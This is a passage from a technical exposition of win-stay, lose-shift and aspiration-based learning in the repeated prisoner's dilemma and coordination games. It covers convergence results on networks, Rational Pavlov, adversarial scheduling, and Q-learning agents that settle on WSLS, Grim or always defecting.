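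In *Win Stay—Lose Shift*, Posch also considers players who average their payoffs over several rounds before comparing the result with an adapting level. Averaging reduces the waste that Robbins identified, but it should also delay the response to a partner who has really started to defect.

Another remedy is to compare one's payoff with the current opponent's. In the large population that Posch analysed in 2001, this leads to full cooperation. The population gets there slowly if the worse-off player just shifts, because the share of exploited players after n rounds is roughly 1/(2n). If the worse-off player copies the opponent instead, the share of players in mutual defection squares every round, for example from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16. Some cooperation survives as long as unconditional defectors make up less than half of the population. When defectors are rare, the players who shift out-earn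 them if T + P < 2R.

In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) study players who use only their own payoffs. Disappointed players switch actions with a probability that depends on how far the payoff fell short of their aspiration level, and aspiration levels occasionally "tremble", meaning that they move at random. The researchers show that this randomness ultimately leads two such players to cooperate most of the time, provided that the players update their aspirations slowly enough and trembles are rare enough. The result covers the prisoner's dilemma as well as two-action games of coordination and common interest.

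Switching in proportion to the shortfall avoids the trap at T = 5.5, because a player with a level of 3.025 who earns 3 is only slightly disappointed and will usually keep cooperating. Slow updating protects cooperation after larger upsets. With η = 0.01, levels of 3 need 69 rounds of unbroken mutual defection to fall halfway to 1, and in each of those rounds both players may switch to C together. Players who are used to mutual defection have levels near 1. If a tremble leads them to experiment and they happen to cooperate at the same time, 3 exceeds both levels and they keep cooperating. However, if each player's level trembles once in a thousand rounds on average, the pair waits about 500 rounds for the first tremble, and that tremble may not be enough to end mutual defection.

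The starting level matters too. *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games* shows that, in games where one outcome is best for everyone, players whose starting level is high enough reach that outcome with probability close to one, under certain assumptions about trembles. Players who start with a high level reject mediocre outcomes at first, which gives them time to find the best one.

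Stubbornness can help a player when players disagree about which outcome is best. Napel (2002) studied a small version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Play becomes efficient in the limit without favouring any particular division. In numerical experiments, players did better if they were slow to adjust the payoff level they counted as a win and slow to switch actions after a major disappointment.

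### Aspiration learning in coordination games

In some games, no fixed level guarantees a good outcome. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag earn 4 each, and two who both hunt hare earn 3 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter 2. A level of 3.5 accepts only the best outcome, but players who open with different choices both lose, both shift, and swap roles forever, like the two drivers. A level of 2.5 allows the same endless swapping and also accepts 3 each from hunting hare. With a level of 1, players who open differently both end up hunting hare, because only the stag hunter shifts. The prisoner's dilemma avoids the endless swapping because the defector's 5 counts as a win, so the defector stays put while the cooperator shifts.

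*Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) extended the model of Karandikar and colleagues to any number of players and actions.

1. Play the current action and observe only one's own payoff.
2. If the payoff is at least A, keep the action. If it falls short by d, keep the action with probability 1 − cd, or with a small fixed probability h if that is larger. Otherwise, pick one of the other actions at random.
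3. Update A as above. With a small probability λ, also add a random number between −ζ and ζ.

The constant c sets how strongly players react to disappointment. Because h is above zero, even a very disappointed player sometimes keeps the same action, which stops the players from swapping endlessly.

Without trembles, the players in any finite game are certain to end up repeating one combination of actions forever. This can be any combination, however bad, because their levels fall to match its payoffs. Trembles get the players out of bad combinations. As λ approaches zero, the players spend almost all of their time near states in which each player's level equals their current payoff, and the share of time in each such state approaches a definite value.

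To find out which states get the largest shares, Chasparis and colleagues turn to what they call strict coordination games. These have a set of desirable action combinations and meet three conditions:

- Everyone earns more at any desirable combination than at any other.
- From any other combination that is not an equilibrium, some player can gain by switching without making anybody else worse off.
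- From any undesirable equilibrium, the players can switch one after another in such a way that those who have switched, and the next in line, are all worse off than at the equilibrium.

The last condition lets discontent spread. When one of two hare hunters tries stag, that player's payoff drops to 0 and the partner's drops from 3 to 2, so both start to experiment. If both try stag, each earns 4, which is above both levels, and they stay with stag.

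By the main theorem, the share of time spent outside the desirable set shrinks to zero as η does, provided that trembles are rare and small and one of two conditions holds. Either every desirable combination gives all players their highest possible payoff, as in the stag hunt, or the payoff differences between players at any combination are smaller than the least that anyone loses by leaving the desirable set.

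The proof compares how easily the players leave each state. After a tremble disturbs a desirable combination, the levels take a number of rounds proportional to 1/η to fall far enough for the players to accept something worse. In each of those rounds, the players have at least some minimum chance of returning to the desirable combination, so the bound on the chance that they fail to return during those rounds shrinks exponentially in 1/η, and halving η roughly squares it. The chance that a tremble dislodges the players from an inferior equilibrium does not shrink this way.

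The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because a defector can earn more there than under mutual cooperation. The result of Karandikar and colleagues is therefore not a special case of it. Chasparis and colleagues found that the proof of that result wrongly assumed a continuity property of the random process, and they supply a corrected analysis of the learning scheme's long-run behavior.

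They also ask whether players who prefer different desirable outcomes are treated equally. In their common-pool game, each user of a shared channel chooses a transmission power and gets through only if their power is strictly higher than everyone else's. The theory predicts that collisions become negligible and that each of n users succeeds in 1/n of the rounds. A simulation with two users and four power levels matched this prediction. But the proof assumes that the payoffs of winners and losers differ little, and in the simulation the two payoffs never differed by more than 0.1, while the winner earned between 0.7 and 0.9. One user could also hold the channel for hundreds of rounds at a time, because with λ = 0.001 the simulated users went about 500 rounds between trembles.

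Other versions of the rule reach efficient outcomes in more games. Chasparis and colleagues describe one by Arieli and Babichenko in which players commit to a series of actions for k rounds, then compare the result with their average payoff over all earlier k-round blocks. If k is large enough, payoffs in any two-player game come close to efficient, meaning that neither player could earn much more without the other earning less. Mood-based rules, which add a content or discontent state, maximize total payoff in almost all games.

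These guarantees depend on the same actions always producing the same payoffs. If payoffs vary at random, a player whose aspiration level has settled at the average will see about half of them as losses. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that research on aspiration learning had not yet dealt with such noise, although it is present in many engineering applications. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) identifies the stable states when the noise is small, in games where players can always reach an equilibrium through a series of changes in which one player at a time improves their own payoff. Which equilibria are stable depends on the improvement paths between them.

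### Copying a neighbour after a loss

*The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) notes that in larger populations, players who switch according to how far their payoff is from a target spend much of their time in states where most of them reach that target. A population with a low target can therefore be satisfied without being cooperative.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, measured this on a square grid with 100 to 400 players on each side. Each player plays with four neighbours and uses the same move against all of them. The payoffs are R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, with b between 1 and 2. A player whose total payoff is at least 4A keeps the current move. Any other player picks a neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's move with probability

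1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/0.1]),

which is close to 1 if the neighbour earns clearly more and close to 0 if the neighbour earns clearly less. This "win-stay, lose-learn" rule needs more information than win-stay, lose-shift, because players must see a neighbour's move and payoff. It is therefore not completely uncoupled.

Starting from equal numbers of cooperators and defectors placed at random, the simulations gave these results.

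| A | Cooperating neighbours a cooperator needs to be satisfied | Cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% for any b |
| 0.2 | 1 | 47% for any b |
| 0.4 | 2 | 70% for b up to 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 3 | Nearly 100% for b up to 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | None, even for b only slightly above 1 |
| 2 | Never satisfied | Survive only for b below 1.05 |

At A = 0, everyone is satisfied and the random starting pattern never changes. At A = 0.2, more than 90% of players are satisfied, many of them defectors exploiting a single cooperating neighbour. At A = 0.8, only a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours is satisfied. Players on the edge of any cooperating cluster are therefore ready to copy neighbouring defectors, who often earn more, and the cluster shrinks from the edge inward.

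Cooperation does best at intermediate levels because these satisfy cooperators in a cluster but not the defectors around it. The limits on b are the points at which some of those defectors earn enough to have no reason to change. At A = 0.4, players need a total of 1.6, which a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns once b reaches 1.6. At A = 0.6, they need 2.4, which a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns once b reaches 1.2.

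At a suitable aspiration level A, cooperation can spread from as few as four players. In a two-by-two block of cooperators, each member has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, while a defector beside the block earns b. If A is at most b/4, the defectors are satisfied and nothing changes. If A is above b/4 but no more than 0.5, the defectors are dissatisfied and copy the better-paid cooperators, who eventually dominate the grid. If A is above 0.5, the cooperators are also dissatisfied, and the block disappears. A lone cooperator earns nothing, so it switches to defection at any A above 0.

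*Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game with voluntary participation* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) added "loners", who opt out of the game. When a loner is paired with a neighbour, both receive 0.3. Cooperation was again highest for A between 0.5 and 0.75. When A was above 0.75, cooperation settled at about 18% instead of dying out, because defectors displace cooperators, loners displace defectors and cooperators displace loners.

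## Many players on a network, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours

Players who shift after a loss, instead of copying a neighbour, need only their own last payoff, however many neighbours they have. The network version of WSLS that mathematicians have studied most has n players, each with a current move, C or D, and with links to some of the others. At every step:

1. Chance picks one link, with all links equally likely.
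2. The two players at its ends play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with their current moves.
3. Both apply WSLS, counting T and R as wins.

Two cooperators therefore keep cooperating, two defectors both become cooperators, a cooperator who meets a defector becomes a defector too, and no other player's move changes.

These same transitions bring two WSLS players back to cooperation two rounds after a mistake. But a player on a network uses one move with every neighbour. A player who has just been exploited by a defector switches to D. Their next partner may be a cooperator who had no part in the exchange, and that partner then switches to D as well. Defection can spread this way before the original two meet again.

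### Cooperation is certain, but the wait varies

On a connected network, universal cooperation is the only absorbing state, because any defector has a link to another player, and playing that link changes at least one move. The players can reach universal cooperation from any state. Playing a defector's link once or twice in a row makes both of its players cooperate and affects nobody else, so k defectors are at most 2k picks of the right links away from universal cooperation. Those picks always have some chance of occurring, so eventually everyone cooperates.

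This works because the order of play is random. The three players in a ring who cycled through DDC, DCD and CDD did so forever because they all moved at once. Three players who are all linked to one another and meet in random pairs take 10.5 steps on average to get from universal defection to universal cooperation.

With more players, the time to reach cooperation depends on the shape of the network. Kittock simulated the process in the early 1990s on two extreme shapes, a ring in which each player has two neighbours and a complete graph in which all players are neighbours. His players followed a special case of the "highest cumulative reward" rule, which Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) tested in a coordination game in *On the Emergence of Social Conventions*. Kittock conjectured that the time to cooperation grows as a power of the number of players, n, on the ring but exponentially on the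 complete graph. Dyer, Goldberg and colleagues (2002) proved both conjectures in *Convergence of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. They showed that players on the ring need at most on the order of n log n steps, where a step is one game between two neighbours.

### Why a ring is fast

Defectors on a ring form unbroken runs. Each run has two end links to cooperators, and playing either one lengthens the run by one player. A run of ℓ defectors also has ℓ − 1 internal links, and playing one turns two defectors into cooperators, so long runs break up much faster than they grow.

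Short runs are harder to get rid of. A lone defector has no inside links and can only turn into a pair, and a long run that breaks in the middle leaves two runs that can each grow again. From some states, therefore, the number of defectors does not fall on average, so the proof needs another measure of progress. Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle*, give each run a weight that depends on its length. In a simplified version, a lone defector has weight 1 and any longer run has a weight of half its length. The table shows the total change in weight over all the links that could affect a run.

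| Length of run | Weight | Change from the two end links | Change from the inside links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | +1 | −3 | −2 |

The expected total weight never rises, and giving the longer runs slightly smaller weights makes the three expected changes that were zero slightly negative. With suitable weights, the expected total shrinks by a fraction of at least ω/n per step, where ω is a small constant. It starts at n or less, so after (n/ω) log(n/ε) steps it is below ε. Since any state with a defector has a total weight of at least about 1, the chance that someone is still defecting by then is at most about ε.

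Each player takes part in two of every n steps on average, so n log n steps amount to only about 2 log n plays per player.

### Why the complete graph is slow

On a complete graph, defectors cannot shelter cooperators from one another by standing in a row. A rough calculation, separate from the published proof, shows what happens instead. Let x be the fraction of players who defect, and let n be large. A randomly chosen pair consists of two defectors with probability x², which removes two defectors. It is a mixed pair with probability 2x(1 − x), which adds one. The expected change in the number of defectors is therefore

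2x(1 − x) − 2x² = 2x(1 − 2x).

The fraction of defectors tends to rise when fewer than half of the players defect and fall when more than half do, so it hovers around one half. Near that level, all four combinations of moves are about equally common, and players average 2.25 points with the usual payoffs, compared with 3 if everyone cooperated.

The players need a long run of unlikely steps to reach cooperation. When a tenth of them defect, a step that adds a defector is 18 times as likely as one that removes two. Calculated from the exact probabilities, the average wait from universal defection is 38 steps with 5 players, 518 with 10 and about 47,700 with 20. For large n, each extra player multiplies the wait by about 1.5. Dyer and colleagues proved a lower bound that also grows exponentially, but more slowly. With high probability, the number of steps is at least on the order of 1.1 to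 the power n.

Starting close to full cooperation hardly helps. With 20 players, of whom only one defects, the average wait is still about 46,100 steps, so a single mistake can undo cooperation for a very long time. The lone defector first turns a cooperator into a second defector. The two defectors then have one link to each other and 36 to cooperators, so the chance that they meet each other before either meets a cooperator is only 1 in 37, compared with 1 in 3 on a large ring.

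### Many links out of every group

The same comparison works on any network. When two defectors play each other, both switch to cooperating, and when a defector plays a cooperator, the cooperator switches to defecting. The number of defectors therefore tends to rise whenever there are more than twice as many links between defectors and cooperators as there are between defectors.

Mossel and Roch, in *Slow Emergence of Cooperation for Win-Stay Lose-Shift on Trees*, turn this observation into a theorem. For any group of players, they divide the number of links leading out of the group by the sum of its members' neighbour counts. That sum counts each inside link twice, so the ratio exceeds 1/2 exactly when the two-to-one condition holds. If the ratio is above 1/2 + ε for every group with between α and β members, then with high probability cooperation takes at least on the order of a^(β − α)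 steps to emerge, where a > 1 depends only on ε. If β − α is a fixed share of n, this lower bound grows exponentially with n. It counts discrete steps, excluding those in which two cooperators meet and nothing changes.

Expanders are networks in which every group up to a certain size has many links to the outside. Large random networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours, d, are a standard example. For the theorem to apply to large groups, d must be at least five. A connected group of k players has at least k − 1 links inside it, so it has at most (d − 2)k + 2 links out. Dividing by dk, the total number of link ends in the group, gives a ratio of at most about (d − 2)/d for large k.

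### Slow cooperation on trees

Convergence is fast on a ring, which has few links, and slow on a complete graph, which has many. Mossel and Roch found that it can also be slow on sparse networks. Their example is a tree, a connected network without loops, which has one link fewer than a ring of the same size.

Cooperation is slow to emerge on a star, a network in which a central player is linked to d outer players, the leaves, who have no other neighbours. When a defecting centre plays a cooperating leaf, the leaf starts to defect. When it plays a defecting leaf, both switch to cooperation, but the centre defects again the next time it meets a leaf that is still defecting. If the centre and k leaves are defecting, the number of defecting leaves rises with probability (d − k)/d and falls with probability k/d. The number therefore tends to stay near d/2, and the players reach full cooperation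 only when chance brings it down to zero. With 20 players, this takes about 1.19 million steps on average if everyone starts by defecting, which is 25 times as long as on a complete graph of the same size.

A single star with a fixed number of leaves still recovers in a time that does not depend on the size of the wider network. To get a recovery time exponential in n, Mossel and Roch join n stars in a row by linking each centre to the next. The stars in this network, called a caterpillar, can reinfect one another, and the proof tracks this reinfection on larger and larger scales.

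1. Count a star as defecting if at least about a quarter of its leaves defect. Over a period of length d⁶, a defecting star stays that way except with a probability of at most 2^(−d/30).
2. During the same period, a defecting star has a chance of at least 1/d¹⁰ of making the star two places along defect as well. That is small, but the process gets d¹⁰⁰ such periods in a row, and the first star very probably keeps defecting throughout.
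3. On this longer timescale, each defecting group of three stars passes defection on to the next group in either direction, with a failure probability of at most 2^(−d/100) each time.

Suppose we draw the row of stars from left to right and time from bottom to top, with an arrow wherever defection passes from one star to another. Mathematicians call this picture oriented percolation, by analogy with a liquid seeping through a porous material in one direction. Defection dies out only if missing arrows form an unbroken barrier from one side of the picture to the other. A barrier across n stars needs a number of missing arrows proportional to n, so it is exponentially unlikely in n, and the players have to wait exponentially long for one.

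This bound is in continuous time. In Mossel and Roch's version of the process, each link has its own clock, which rings at random intervals averaging one unit of time, and the players at the link's ends play when it rings. A network with m links therefore has about m steps per unit of time, so the n log n steps on a ring take about log n units. The choice of clock makes no real difference to the exponential bounds.

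The theorem holds only if d is large enough, and one inequality in the proof, taken literally, requires players with around two million neighbours. The true threshold is probably far lower, given how slow a star with 19 leaves already is. Mossel and Roch leave open whether every large tree is slow once its players have enough neighbours, and whether rings, lines and their close variants are the only fast networks.

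Their theorems do not cover square grids either. Szabó and Fáth cite Fort and Viola's simulations of spatial versions of the rule, in which the sizes of the clusters of cooperators and defectors followed a power law, with many small clusters and a few very large ones.

Some rules converge faster than WSLS but to a worse outcome. Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011), in *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, studied players who pick a random neighbour and copy that neighbour's move with a probability proportional to how much more the neighbour earned. In the prisoner's dilemma, these imitators quickly settle on universal defection on both the ring and the complete graph. On the ring, with random opening moves, they do so within a number of rounds proportional to n. WSLS players on a large complete graph take impractically long to settle, but about half of them are cooperating at any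 time.

### Rational Pavlov

Dyer and Mohanaraj propose a more cautious version of WSLS, called Rational Pavlov, that gives permanent defectors less to exploit. After mutual defection, each player independently cooperates with probability p. In memory-one notation the strategy is (1, 0, 0, p), so p = 1 gives ordinary WSLS and p = 0 gives Grim.

Against a permanent defector, a Rational Pavlov player cooperates in a fraction p/(1 + p) of rounds. With the usual payoffs, the defector then averages (5p + 1)/(1 + p) points per round, which is 3 at p = 1, 2.86 at p = 0.87 and 2.33 at p = 0.5. Lowering p therefore protects the player, but it also makes two defectors less likely to return to cooperation together. Dyer and Mohanaraj asked how far p can fall before a ring of n such players stops reaching cooperation quickly. They measure time in discrete steps, and one randomly chosen pair of neighbours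 plays in each step.

| Value of p | Result on a ring |
|---|---|
| 0.870 or more | Universal cooperation within order n log n steps |
| Small but above 0 | Exponentially many steps to cooperation, starting from universal defection |
| 0 | Universal defection within about n(n − 1)/2 steps, if anyone defects at the start |

The result for high p comes from the weights described above. When p is below 1, playing a link inside a run of defectors may convert only one of them or neither, so runs break up more slowly. This makes the inequalities the weights must satisfy harder to meet, and when p is below about 0.870, this way of choosing the weights fails.

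At p = 0, no player returns to cooperation. A lone defector grows into a run of defectors, which gains a member whenever one of the two links at its ends is chosen. This happens every n/2 steps on average, so adding the other n − 1 players takes an average of n(n − 1)/2 steps, or 4,950 steps for 100 players.

When p is small but positive, a few players are always trying cooperation, but their defecting neighbours soon draw them back to defection. Before everyone cooperates, the ring must contain a run of at least n/4 cooperators. Dyer and Mohanaraj show that the chance of finding a run of ℓ cooperators at any given place shrinks at least as fast as (1 + p³)^(−ℓ), up to a constant factor, so a run of n/4 takes exponentially many steps to appear. Their argument works for all p below some positive value, which they do not calculate.

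To explore the gap between the two results, they ran simulations from universal defection for at most 43 million steps and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The time to cooperation dropped sharply between p = 0.5 and p = 0.6. At lower values of p, cooperation often took too long to measure, and the share of cooperators when the simulations stopped was roughly p. When p is small, this share reflects a balance between two kinds of switch. A defector among defectors becomes a cooperator with probability p each time one of its two links is selected, while a cooperator among defectors always switches back the next time one of its links is selected.

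The simulations suggest that the real boundary is nearer 0.55 and that the 0.870 comes from the limits of the proof. Nowak and Sigmund's evolved strategy, a near copy of WSLS that cooperated after 94.6% of mutual defections, is within the proven range.

In a second version, two defectors jointly choose either to cooperate, with probability p, or to keep defecting. This prevents one from cooperating while the other defects, which can happen when they choose independently. Convergence is then provably fast for p of 0.699 or more, and the apparent boundary in simulations falls to between 0.3 and 0.4. Dyer and Mohanaraj suggest that players could justify a joint choice without communicating by "superrationality", the idea that people who reason alike can count on reaching the same decision. But the choice is random, and reasoning alike does not ensure that both players get the same random result.

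They conclude that players can safely choose p = 0.870 and still cooperate quickly, but this conclusion assumes a ring on which everybody uses the rule. One permanent defector would remove the absorbing state, because that player's neighbours would keep switching back to D. The theorems do not cover how far defection would then spread.

Caution does not help on a complete graph either. Repeating the drift calculation with Rational Pavlov players gives an expected change of 2x(1 − (1 + p)x), so the fraction of defectors hovers around 1/(1 + p), which is above one half for every p below 1. Dyer and Mohanaraj leave open whether Rational Pavlov players can cooperate quickly, for any p, on any network with more than two neighbours per player on average.

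### When someone else chooses who plays

All of these results assume that links are chosen at random. People and machines often meet in a more regular order, which can prevent cooperation forever. This happens, for example, when three players in a ring start with C, D and C and their links come up in strict rotation.

| Link played | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C | D | C |
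| 1 and 2 | D | D | C |
| 2 and 3 | D | D | D |
| 3 and 1 | C | D | C |

After three plays they are back where they began.

In *Adversarial Scheduling in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Istrate, Marathe and Ravi (2008) study what an opponent can do by controlling the order of play. They require the schedule to be somewhat fair, so that the opponent can't choose the same link forever. A schedule is b-fair if, between two consecutive turns of any link or player, no other link or player gets more than b turns.

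An opponent who chooses both players can block cooperation on any connected network with more than one link, even under a 2-fair schedule. The opponent does this by choosing each link to share exactly one player with the link before it. All players can come to cooperate only when the last two defectors play each other. But one of the two players on each new link has just played a third player, and two players always have the same move after playing each other. So if the two players on the new link are both defecting, the third player is too, and they are not the last two defectors. On a tree, the opponent can walk along the branches and back, which uses each link at most twice.

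If every link must come up exactly once per round in a fixed order, the opponent is weaker but can still block cooperation on most network shapes, including all those with a loop of four or more players. However, Istrate and colleagues checked by computer that a line of six players reaches cooperation under every such order.

The opponent loses most of this power when it can choose only one player and that player picks a neighbour at random. If the opponent takes the players in a fixed order, one turn each per round, cooperation is certain on every network in which everyone has a neighbour. The proof treats the random choices as the moves of a second player who wants cooperation. From any state, this second player has a series of choices that leads to universal cooperation, whatever fixed order the opponent has chosen. Random choices match that series with positive probability, and the players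 get infinitely many attempts.

Looser fairness rules restore some of the opponent's power on particular networks. On a star, each leaf has only one neighbour, so choosing a leaf amounts to choosing a link, and a 3-fair opponent can block cooperation without watching the game. On a triangle, a 2-fair opponent can block it by reacting to the players' moves. Such cases seem to be rare. Istrate and colleagues show that when large random networks have enough links that no player is likely to be isolated, almost all of them reach cooperation against any opponent who chooses one player at a time and obeys some fixed limit on unfairness.

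These results concern whether cooperation arrives and reveal little about how long it takes. In simulations on a ring with several fixed orders of players and random partners, the average time rose from about 6 or 7 rounds with 16 players to between 20 and 22 rounds with 1,024. Every player gets one turn per round, so 1,024 players needed about 21,000 plays, while a complete graph with only 20 players needs more. Each doubling of the ring added about two rounds, which fits the n log n bound for random links. Istrate and colleagues could not prove such a bound for fixed orders, because the argument for the ring relies on the random choice of links to make the weight fall on average. Their own proof guarantees cooperation only within exponential time.

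## Reinforcement learners that arrive at win-stay, lose-shift

The players on these networks have WSLS built in, but computer programs can also learn the rule without being given a strategy. Most of the research uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method in which a program estimates how much each action will earn in the long run and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Even when WSLS is stable for two such learners, meaning that neither would abandon it once both use it, they may rarely find it.

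### Learning with one round of memory

A Q-learner with memory one has four states, one for each possible outcome of the previous round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own move listed first. In each state it keeps one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, so it stores eight numbers. Let Q(s, a) be the estimate for action a in state s. Every round goes as follows.

1. Look up the two estimates for the current state.
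2. With probability 1 − ε, take the action with the higher estimate. Otherwise, pick an action at random.
3. Observe the payoff and the new state s′, and update the estimate for the action just taken:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[payoff + δ × (higher estimate in s′) − Q(s, a)].

Here ε is the exploration rate, α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. The formula resembles the one for a moving aspiration level, but it also includes the value of the state that the action leads to. A learner can therefore discover that defecting against a cooperator gives a high immediate payoff but leads to low payoffs later.

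The learner's greedy policy takes the action with the higher estimate in each state, so it is one of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. It is WSLS if the higher estimate is for cooperating after CC and DD, and for defecting after CD and DC. The learner has no aspiration level. It doesn't need to observe its partner's move, because the four payoffs differ and it can infer the move from its own payoff. Q-learning is therefore completely uncoupled in this game.

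The estimates change slowly. Suppose R = 4, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, and all estimates start at zero. If two learners keep cooperating, the estimate for cooperating after CC rises to 0.8, then to 1.58, and approaches 40, which is the discounted value of earning 4 forever. The estimate takes about 34 rounds to reach 20.

### Policies that are best responses to themselves

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) worked out which of the 16 policies can be resting points when both learners use the same one. One learner keeps its policy fixed while the other learns the best response to it, and then they swap roles. A shared policy is a resting point if it is the best response to itself in all four states.

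Suppose the partner plays WSLS, the payoffs are T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, and δ is 0.9. After CC or DD, the partner cooperates. If the learner also cooperates, it earns 4 in every round, for a discounted total of 40. If it defects, it earns 6, then 1, then 4 in every later round, for a discounted total of 39.3. After CD or DC, the partner defects, and similar calculations give the second row of the table.

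| Previous round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC or DD | 40 | 39.3 | Cooperate |
| CD or DC | 33.3 | 37 | Defect |

The best choices are exactly those of WSLS. Defecting is better in the second row at any δ. Cooperating is better in the first row only if δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), the same condition under which WSLS deters a single deliberate defection. When δ is lower, the best response to WSLS is to always defect.

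Usui and Ueda solved the equations for all 16 policies and found that only three were resting points over a range of discount factors.

| Policy | Condition | With T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 | With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | None | Any δ | Any δ |
| Grim | δ > (T − R)/(T − P) | δ > 0.4 | δ > 0.5 |
| WSLS | δ > (T − R)/(R − P) | δ > 0.67 | Never |

Grim deters defection at lower discount factors than WSLS because the defector loses R − P in every later round instead of in one. With the usual payoffs (last column), it is the only one of the three cooperative policies that can be a resting point. Tit-for-tat is a resting point only with special payoffs and one exact value of δ, because a learner who faces it generally does better to stop retaliating.

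Usui and Ueda left open whether two learners could also settle on different policies. *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games* (2021) answered this question for the prisoner's dilemma by mapping the best responses to every pair of policies. It found exactly three absorbing states: both learners always defect, both play Grim, or both play WSLS.

A learner with a longer memory could punish a defection for two rounds, which would deter it even with the usual payoffs. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) applies the same equations to longer memories. With two rounds of memory, there are 16 states and 65,536 deterministic policies. Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, combined Q-learning with evolutionary selection in a population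 of 100, using the usual payoffs and an error rate of 2%. Memory-two strategies ended up as 61% of the population, and the overall cooperation rate was 81%. The 61% includes all memory-two strategies, so it isn't evidence that the programs learned a two-round version of WSLS.

### How learners get stuck on the wrong policy

The value equations assume that the learner knows the exact value of every action. A Q-learner has to estimate these values by trying the actions, and its estimates are guaranteed to converge to the exact values only if its partner's strategy stays fixed and the learner tries both actions in every state infinitely often.

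Usui and Ueda ran simulations with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01 to see how much this matters. Against a partner that always played WSLS, the learner learned WSLS at δ = 0.9 and always defecting at δ = 0.2, as predicted. Against a Grim partner at δ = 0.2, it should also have learned always to defect, but it learned Grim.

The learner gets only one chance to defect against a cooperating Grim player, because Grim never cooperates again after a defection. If the learner's estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation starts at zero, that one defection raises it to about 1.2, although the true value is 6.25. The learner updates its estimate for cooperating in every round until then, so that estimate stays higher. When Usui and Ueda made the Grim player choose the wrong move 1% of the time, the pair returned to mutual cooperation often enough for the learner to correct its estimate for defecting, and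 it learned always to defect.

### How often two learners reach WSLS

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured how often two learners reach WSLS when both learn at the same time. They tested two versions of the game with R = 1 and P = 0, using either T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 or T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. Their learners use Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. It values the next state by averaging over the actions the learner is likely to take, including random ones, while Q-learning uses the value of the best action.

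Constant exploration has the same effect as mistakes. A learner that picks at random with probability ε makes the opposite of its preferred move with probability ε/2. By Barfuss and Meylahn's formula, WSLS is then a resting point if

δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²].

With T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, the required discount factor is 0.50 without exploration, 0.60 at ε = 0.1 and 0.93 at ε = 0.3. When ε exceeds about 0.33, no discount factor is high enough. Exploration makes deterrence harder because the partner sometimes defects after the learner cooperates, and sometimes cooperates when it should punish.

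Even rare exploration can rule out Grim. A very patient learner stuck in mutual defection has a reason to keep trying cooperation, because the partner may try it at the same moment and the pair can then cooperate for a long time. At δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this incentive is strong enough to make Grim unstable in the game with T = 1.5, but not quite in the game with T = 1.25.

Even when WSLS is a resting point, the chance of reaching it depends greatly on how the learners update their estimates.

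| How the learners update | How often they reach WSLS |
|---|---|
| Both switch to an exact best response | From at most 1.6% of starting pairs |
| Small steps, using exact averages | From at most 40–50% of random starting estimates |
| Steps based on batches of sampled rounds | In over 80% of runs |

The first row covers all possible payoffs, discount factors and exploration rates. There are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of policies, so 1.6% is four pairs, including the one in which both learners already play WSLS. Learners rarely find WSLS this way because always defecting is the best response to someone who always defects and to someone who always cooperates.

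For the second row, Barfuss and Meylahn started the learners from 250 random sets of estimates, with δ = 0.99. Updates used the exact average result of each action against the partner's current policy, but moved the estimates only part of the way towards it. The learners reached WSLS from 40–50% of starts only when the learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1. Outside that range, more than half of the starts led to mutual defection.

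The learners in the third row had worse information and cooperated more. They kept their policies fixed for 2,048 or 4,096 rounds at a time and then updated their estimates from those rounds, so chance affected every update. With α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, the share of the 1,000 runs in WSLS rose steadily to over 80%, while the shares in Grim and always defecting rose at first and then fell. At many other settings, the share in WSLS was close to 100% after two million rounds, but it was low at ε = 0.3.

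Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random errors dislodge learners from the other two policies more easily than from WSLS. A rough calculation supports this in the game with T = 1.5. At δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a learner facing a permanent defector values defecting only 0.22 more than cooperating in each state, so a fairly small error in its estimates can change its policy. Between two WSLS players, the corresponding gaps are 0.32 after CC or DD and 1.02 after CD or DC. However, payoffs also vary more between WSLS players, which makes their estimates noisier, so the comparison is not decisive.

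Better information can lead two learners more reliably to mutual defection, whereas it can only help a single program learning in a fixed environment.

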